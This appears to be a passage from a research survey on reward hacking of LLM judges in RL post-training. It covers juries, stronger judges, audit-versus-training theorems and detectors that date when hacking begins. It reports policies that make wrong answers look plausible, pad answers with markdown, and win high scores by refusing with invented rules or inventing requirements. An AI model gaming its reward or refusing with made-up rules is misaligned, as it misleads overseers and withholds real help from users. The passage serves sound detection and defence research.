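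This reward also worked in training. Zhou repeated the self-play runs with the judge solving each problem blind. Over three runs of two rounds each, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the rate at which the ordinary judge accepted wrong answers on the same problems rose from 65% to 89%. The result was similar for a Gemma-3-12B policy. Hacking appeared in three of five runs when the policy's own verdicts were the reward, and in none of three runs when Qwen3-4B solved the problems blind. The reward prevented hacking, but the policies' accuracy stayed about the same.

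These runs were short, used only grade-school maths, and tested only blind solving. A judge that writes its own answer first with the response already in its prompt did almost as well on fixed answers, but a policy might learn to write text that pulls the judge's answer towards the policy's.

Blind solving may also take little compute in GRPO, because the judge's answer depends only on the prompt and one solution can serve every response in a group. But if that solution is wrong, the judge grades the whole group against it and rewards responses that make the same mistake.

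Having a judge commit to its own solution before grading helps only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou tested this on coding problems with best-of-16, measuring how far the judge's pass rate for the chosen programs exceeded their pass rate on the real tests. Committing to a solution first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

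The coding result also shows why the method needs a checkable answer. Two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge couldn't test for a match. It sketched its own solution and then scored the program, so the last step was again a judgment of text the policy had written. Essays and advice have the same problem. A judge could write its own essay first, but the policy's essay would never match it exactly, and the judge's preferences would again affect the comparison. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

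### Juries

Averaging a jury's verdicts reduces random noise and cancels biases in opposite directions, but it cannot remove a bias that all the judges share.

By Soumik's scores, a jury that averaged the verdicts of the five judges would have a length preference of 0.18, the average of theirs. Claude and GPT-4o lower that average because they lean slightly towards shorter answers. The jury's preference for markdown would be 0.53, because all five judges favour it. A policy trained on this jury would have less reason to pad its answers than one trained on Llama alone, but more reason to add headings.

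Juries should help most with biases that only one judge has. In tests by Fein and colleagues, for instance, each reward model favoured the styles of particular language models.

Zhou found that judges from different model families shared a weakness. The policy had trained only on its own verdicts, but the other judges also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. Zhou then tested a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three. In the 55% run, Llama alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges added almost nothing. Three independent judges with the same individual rates would have accepted 47% together.

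Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that it accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in the training also accepted more of them, 85% instead of 56%, and the policy's accuracy didn't change. Zhou explains this with a short proof. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, the same is true of any panel in which an extra vote to accept never turns the verdict into a rejection. Changing the voting rule moves the threshold, but the policy can still raise its reward by making wrong answers look more plausible. The panel's members were small models judging grade-school maths, and a panel of stronger judges might share fewer errors.

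A strict rule still has one advantage over averaging, because it replaces some wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, which seem to do less damage in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compared checkers deliberately weakened to make one kind of error or the other. As errors increased, the policy's loss of true reward rose 2.3 times as steeply with wrong acceptances as with wrong rejections. That figure comes from four checkers, none of them an LLM judge.

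### Stronger judges

Developers can also use a more accurate judge. Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidates against the majority verdict of three frontier models before choosing the two judges for their rubric-based training runs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on only 76% of the science criteria, and across both subjects it wrongly marked criteria as met two to four times as often as GPT-OSS-120B.

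This difference grew in training, where GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much wrong credit as GPT-OSS-120B. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the original policy with seven billion.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the stronger judge made them less often. This agrees with Zhou's finding that judges share blind spots, and it suggests that a jury of these two would have the same ones.

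Even the stronger judge couldn't correct for what the rubric left out. After the policy was trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the three frontier models preferred it on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

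Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and the share the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the share met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest trying more criteria of this second type but did not test whether they would stop the decline.

The damage was smaller with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Overall quality, judged without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points on medical questions, compared with 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. On science questions, it fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65.

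A developer who can afford only the weaker judge could still stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were when the policy didn't see the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models scored the policy highest. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising until the end of training, so they could not show when to stop. Each configuration had only one training run, and the frontier models that served as the standard may have blind spots.

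## Why a test on fixed examples cannot show that debiasing will last

Developers usually test a debiasing method on the audit distribution, a fixed set of responses that existed before training. A good result shows that the method works on those responses, but training produces new ones, and the judge's scores determine which of them become common. The result is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in training when the policy controls the feature that biases the judge, and much stronger evidence when the software randomises that feature, as it can with answer order.

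### The argument, premise by premise

The judge's score depends on the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and the software's settings $z$. Suppose an audit and a training run use the same prompts and the same rule for ordering the answers. They then draw their examples from these distributions:

$$\text{audit: } D(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{aud}}(y\mid x)\,p(z\mid x) \qquad\quad \text{training: } D(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)$$

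Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{aud}}$ is the mix of models that wrote the audit responses, $\pi$ is the policy, and $p(z\mid x)$ is the rule for the order. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers measure a bias, and its removal, on the audit distribution.
2. Training puts $\pi$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{aud}}$, and $\pi$ keeps changing.
3. For length, tone or any other feature of the response, the reward itself causes the change, because it makes high-scoring responses more common.
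4. For a randomised order, $p(z\mid x)$ is the same in both formulas, and no policy can change it.

So training will change what a test of length or tone bias measures, but not what a test of order bias measures.

This is worse than the usual problem of testing on unrepresentative data, because training makes the responses that the correction overrates more common. Suppose a correction works on 99.9% of responses and overrates the other 0.1% by 0.3 points. An audit of 1,000 responses would contain about one of these, so the correction would pass. If the responses are otherwise equally good and $\beta$ is 0.04, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of an overrated response by about 1,800, so overrated responses make up 64% of the policy's output.

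### When the answers become close in quality

A good objection to the claim about order is that a developer who measures order bias on ordinary pairs of answers could underestimate the bias during training. As Pan and colleagues note, order bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, and a policy's answers tend to become more alike as it improves. If the comparison answer also comes from the policy, the two may be close from the start.

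The win-probability formula $\sigma(d + bz)$ shows how far the objection goes. The table uses a modest order bias, $b = 0.5$.

| Judge's gap $d$ | Wins when first | Wins when second | Difference | Average of both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 11 points | 87% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 20 points | 72% |
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 points | 50% |

If the audit pairs had a gap of 2, the developer would measure an order effect of 11 points. Once training had made the answers equal, the effect would be 24 points, even though $b$ never changed. So the objection is right about the measured size of the bias.

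With balanced orders, a larger order effect can slow learning but gives the policy nothing to exploit, because the average of both orders still rises only with the judge's rating of the answer, even at gaps that the audit never covered. A developer who wants to know how much it slows learning should measure the order effect on pairs of answers from the policy itself, and repeat the measurement late in training.

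The software does have to keep the order balanced. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a way to do this with a pairwise judge. For each prompt, the software samples 16 responses, arranges them in a ring and has the judge compare each with the next. This takes 16 calls to the judge, instead of 120 for every possible pair, and each response appears once in first place and once in second. The paper describes this as cancelling position bias. The cancellation is exact if first place adds the same amount to every response's score. Otherwise some bias remains, because a response meets a different neighbour in each position and one contest may be closer than the other. If the software arranges the responses without using their content, what remains is only noise.

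### What no audit score can show

Lamparth and colleagues formalized the gap between audit and training in two theorems for features that the policy controls. They define a feature $\phi_j$ as a function of the prompt and the response, so their framework does not cover answer order.

They first fit the judge's score $r$ to all the features at once on the audit distribution. The fitted coefficient $g_i$ measures how much the score relies on feature $i$. The standard correction subtracts that part:

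$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the audit distribution, the coefficient for feature $i$ is now exactly zero, and the other coefficients are unchanged. An audit for length bias will always pass, because it uses the same responses that the developer used to remove the bias.

What matters is how the correction changes the trained policy. Let $\pi$ be the best policy for the original score and $\pi'$ the best policy for the corrected one. Two kinds of change describe the outcome:

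$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$$

$\Delta_j$ is the drift in another feature unrelated to quality, such as confidence, and $\Delta J$ is the change in the true reward $R$. The correction succeeded if quality rises and no such feature drifts. If quality rises but another feature drifts, Lamparth and colleagues call the success contaminated. Drift without a gain in quality is bias substitution, and a loss of quality without drift is overcorrection.

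No score computed on the audit distribution can separate these four outcomes, a result called the *insufficiency theorem*. The proof constructs four starting models and keeps everything else fixed, including the audit responses, the judge, the correction and $\beta$. The original scores, corrected scores, true rewards and features on the audit set are then identical in all four cases, and so is any statistic calculated from them, including ranking accuracy, win rates, and correlations between score and length. The theorem holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit response.

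The numbers below are invented and use the same Gaussian setting. The judge gives 1 point per unit of length, 0.6 per unit of confidence and 1 per unit of completeness, and only completeness affects quality. The developer subtracts the length reward exactly, and $\beta$ is 1. The four starting models differ in how length correlates with the other two features.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with completeness | Confidence drift | Change in quality | Outcome |
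| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The judge and the correction are the same in every row. The last row is like the earlier case where rewarding length indirectly made answers more complete. The audit can't detect this because the responses it uses were written by other models.

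That suggests getting around the theorem by auditing the judge on the starting model's own responses. In principle, a developer who knew their true rewards could weight each response by $e^{r'/\beta}$ and calculate what the best policy would do. This works for light training. But if the scores are Gaussian and training raises the average score by three standard deviations, a few extreme responses carry almost all the weight, and 10,000 responses have an effective sample size of about one. The developer would need responses that the starting model rarely writes.

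Metrics that depend only on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the judge's scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. A correction usually changes the spread of the scores, so it can strengthen or weaken training without changing ranking accuracy. GRPO's rescaling removes much of this effect.

### What is enough, and on what assumptions

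Under the *sufficiency theorem*, the developer can tell the four outcomes apart if they also measure the two optimised policies and track the other features. This is nearly true by definition, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta J$, which are averages over those policies' responses. The theorem is useful mainly because it specifies what to measure.

The theorem assumes that the scores and features are bounded on the reference model's responses, that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. These assumptions are fairly mild, but the last can fail for real text, because a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. The theorem also applies to the exact best policy under the KL penalty, which a real training run only approximates.

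The larger difficulty is that the theorem assumes the true reward is known, so on open-ended tasks a developer has to use a stand-in such as a second judge. The developer must also specify which features are irrelevant to quality. If they count length as relevant, drift towards longer answers no longer counts as substitution.

The theorem tracks only averages. If half of a policy's answers became much more confident and half much less, average confidence could stay the same. The theorem also can't detect drift in a feature that nobody measures. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a successful test rules out substitution only among the features it tracked.

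They also surveyed 30 published papers on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to certify success in this sense. For five of the methods, true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of these were LOESS and the linear probe, where the drop appeared in the researchers' own retests. Another 12 papers showed that their trained policies improved but didn't report drift across a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure any change in the trained policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, even though a length penalty discourages hedging.

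Many of these methods may well work, even though the evidence is missing. Most of the surveyed papers concern trained reward models, so the survey can't show how often researchers test prompted judges properly. There is some evidence that good audit scores mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy.

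### Similar judges, different policies

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Meta and Yale, March 2026) directly compared audit results with training results. It used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce that judge's scores from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.

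The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 examples using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The responses in this audit came from a pool of other language models. The researchers then trained policies against each judge with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference judge score the results.

| Judge used in training | Agreement on fixed examples | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
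| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 8B, reasoning, without the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, without the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell as hacking set in |

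Agreement on fixed examples did not predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that hacked it, while one of the lowest-scoring judges produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking, but all of them eventually gave most policies close to the maximum score while the reference judge's scores fell. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

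The reference judge's high scores were also misleading, because they came from the refusals with invented rules described earlier. The researchers inspected over 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and all of them used this strategy. The reference judge's prompt already had rules against such tricks, and the researchers added more, but the judge still gave the refusals high scores.

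GPT-4.1, another strong judge, made the same mistake. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, it preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which put this small model ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Policies trained from the two Qwen models did worse there, so the result also depended on the starting model.

The small judges probably copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Policies that found those weaknesses in a small judge could then exploit them in the reference judge. Judges that hadn't learned from the reference judge's reasoning didn't produce such policies, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

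The researchers ran a smaller experiment with pairwise judges, using Qwen3-8B as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. After fine-tuning, the judge that reasoned picked the reference judge's preferred answer 94.8% of the time and the other judge 90.0%. The policies diverged in the same way as before. The reward for each response was its win rate against the others in its group:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[J(y_i,y_j)=y_i\big]$$

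The account of this experiment doesn't specify which response came first in each comparison, or whether the software judged each pair in both orders. It does note that the average reward is the same in every group, which is true if each pair has exactly one winner, as it would if judged once. Still, order bias is unlikely to explain the divergence. The policy produced all the responses in a group from the same prompt, so their numbering is unrelated to their content, and a fixed order by number would add only noise. The successful policy instead invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

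### A test that includes training

These results suggest a test that a developer could run before full training. It adapts the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues, who advise using at least two reference policies of different lineages and tracking at least three features.

1. Choose the features to track before training starts, including length, stated confidence and sycophancy.
2. Choose two starting models from different families.
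3. Optimise each model once against the original judge and once against the debiased judge, with the same prompts and settings. Use best-of-N first, then a short GRPO run.
4. Compare the tracked features in the untrained model and both optimised versions.
5. Measure quality with a second judge whose verdict never enters the reward, and with questions that have known answers.
6. Read a sample of the highest-scoring responses.

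The comparison should include the untrained model, because a correction can make answers shorter than in the uncorrected run but still longer than before training. The test should also record the spread of the judge's scores before and after the correction, because a smaller drift could result from weaker training.

Length, confidence and sycophancy are sensible features to start with because they tend to change together. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Controlling for model and prompt, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, though the link didn't reliably appear when they asked the models for a simple verdict. The clearest reason to track confidence is the GRPO runs in which a length penalty led to overconfident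 and less accurate answers.

Best-of-N takes little compute, but it can only choose among responses the starting model already writes. If one response in 10,000 has a feature the judge overrates, a sample of 64 will include one only 0.6% of the time. Training can slowly find such a feature and then reinforce it. In the Meta and Yale runs, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a run of 500 steps would probably have missed the strategy. A short run can show that a debiasing method fails, but it gives much weaker evidence that a method will last.

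A second judge can also be fooled, as GPT-4.1 was. Questions with known answers are a better check when available, and a person who reads 100 responses can notice a refusal that two judges scored highly. Developers can also stop a run before the training judge's score peaks. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* took its final policy from step 20 to limit drift, although a different checkpoint had the highest judge score.

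### Finding when hacking starts

A developer who keeps checkpoints also needs to know which ones to trust. The CHERRL training environment of Wang and colleagues shows how a clean second judge can help. At each training step $t$, they calculated the average gap between the biased and clean scores of the $N_t$ sampled responses:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(J_{\text{biased}}(i) - J_{\text{clean}}(i)\big)$$

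They also calculated $M(t)$, the percentage of top-scoring responses (those with a biased score of at least 0.99) that had the rewarded feature, but only for steps with at least 20 such responses. They smoothed both measures over five steps. To date the onset, they used 12 pairs of thresholds, combining a gap of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 with a share of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%.

Requiring both signals avoids some false alarms. The gap could rise simply because the feature spread among mediocre answers, and the feature could be common simply because the task calls for it. To check whether people could recognise the features, five of the researchers labelled 120 responses without knowing which training step each came from. All five gave the same label to 85 of them, and at least four agreed on 101.

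Outside CHERRL, a developer doesn't know which feature to count and can only track $G(t)$, the gap between the training judge's scores and a second judge's. The two judges may use their scales differently, so the change in the gap matters more than its size. If both judges overrate the same text, the gap may never widen.

So Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model that searches training logs for signs of hacking. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not to the clean scores or the planted bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a feature that may have spread, measures that feature with its own code, and narrows down the training step where the feature began to spread. They tested the agent on the six runs in which the policy had hacked the judge, and compared it with two simpler monitors and with Claude Code, a general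 coding agent.

| Detector | Total distance from the reference onsets | Runs missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, four different models | 198 to 420 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Simple monitor | 217 steps on three runs | 3 of 6 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 300 steps on three runs | 3 of 6 |

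The better version of the agent was off by 20 steps per run on average. Most of its error came from the format bias on VerInstruct, where it chose step 383 and the reference was step 301, though that reference depended heavily on the thresholds. The simple monitors examined 16 training steps separately, with three responses from each. A single response with a friendly closing phrase looks normal, so the habit becomes obvious only when the detector compares steps.

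Because the agent looks for whatever has changed, it could also find features that a developer forgot to track. The evidence for this is limited. Each run had one planted bias worth half a point, which is probably easier to find than several weak biases that spread together. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. The agent analyzed the logs of finished runs, which suits a trial run before the main one but doesn't show that it could stop hacking while a run is in progress.
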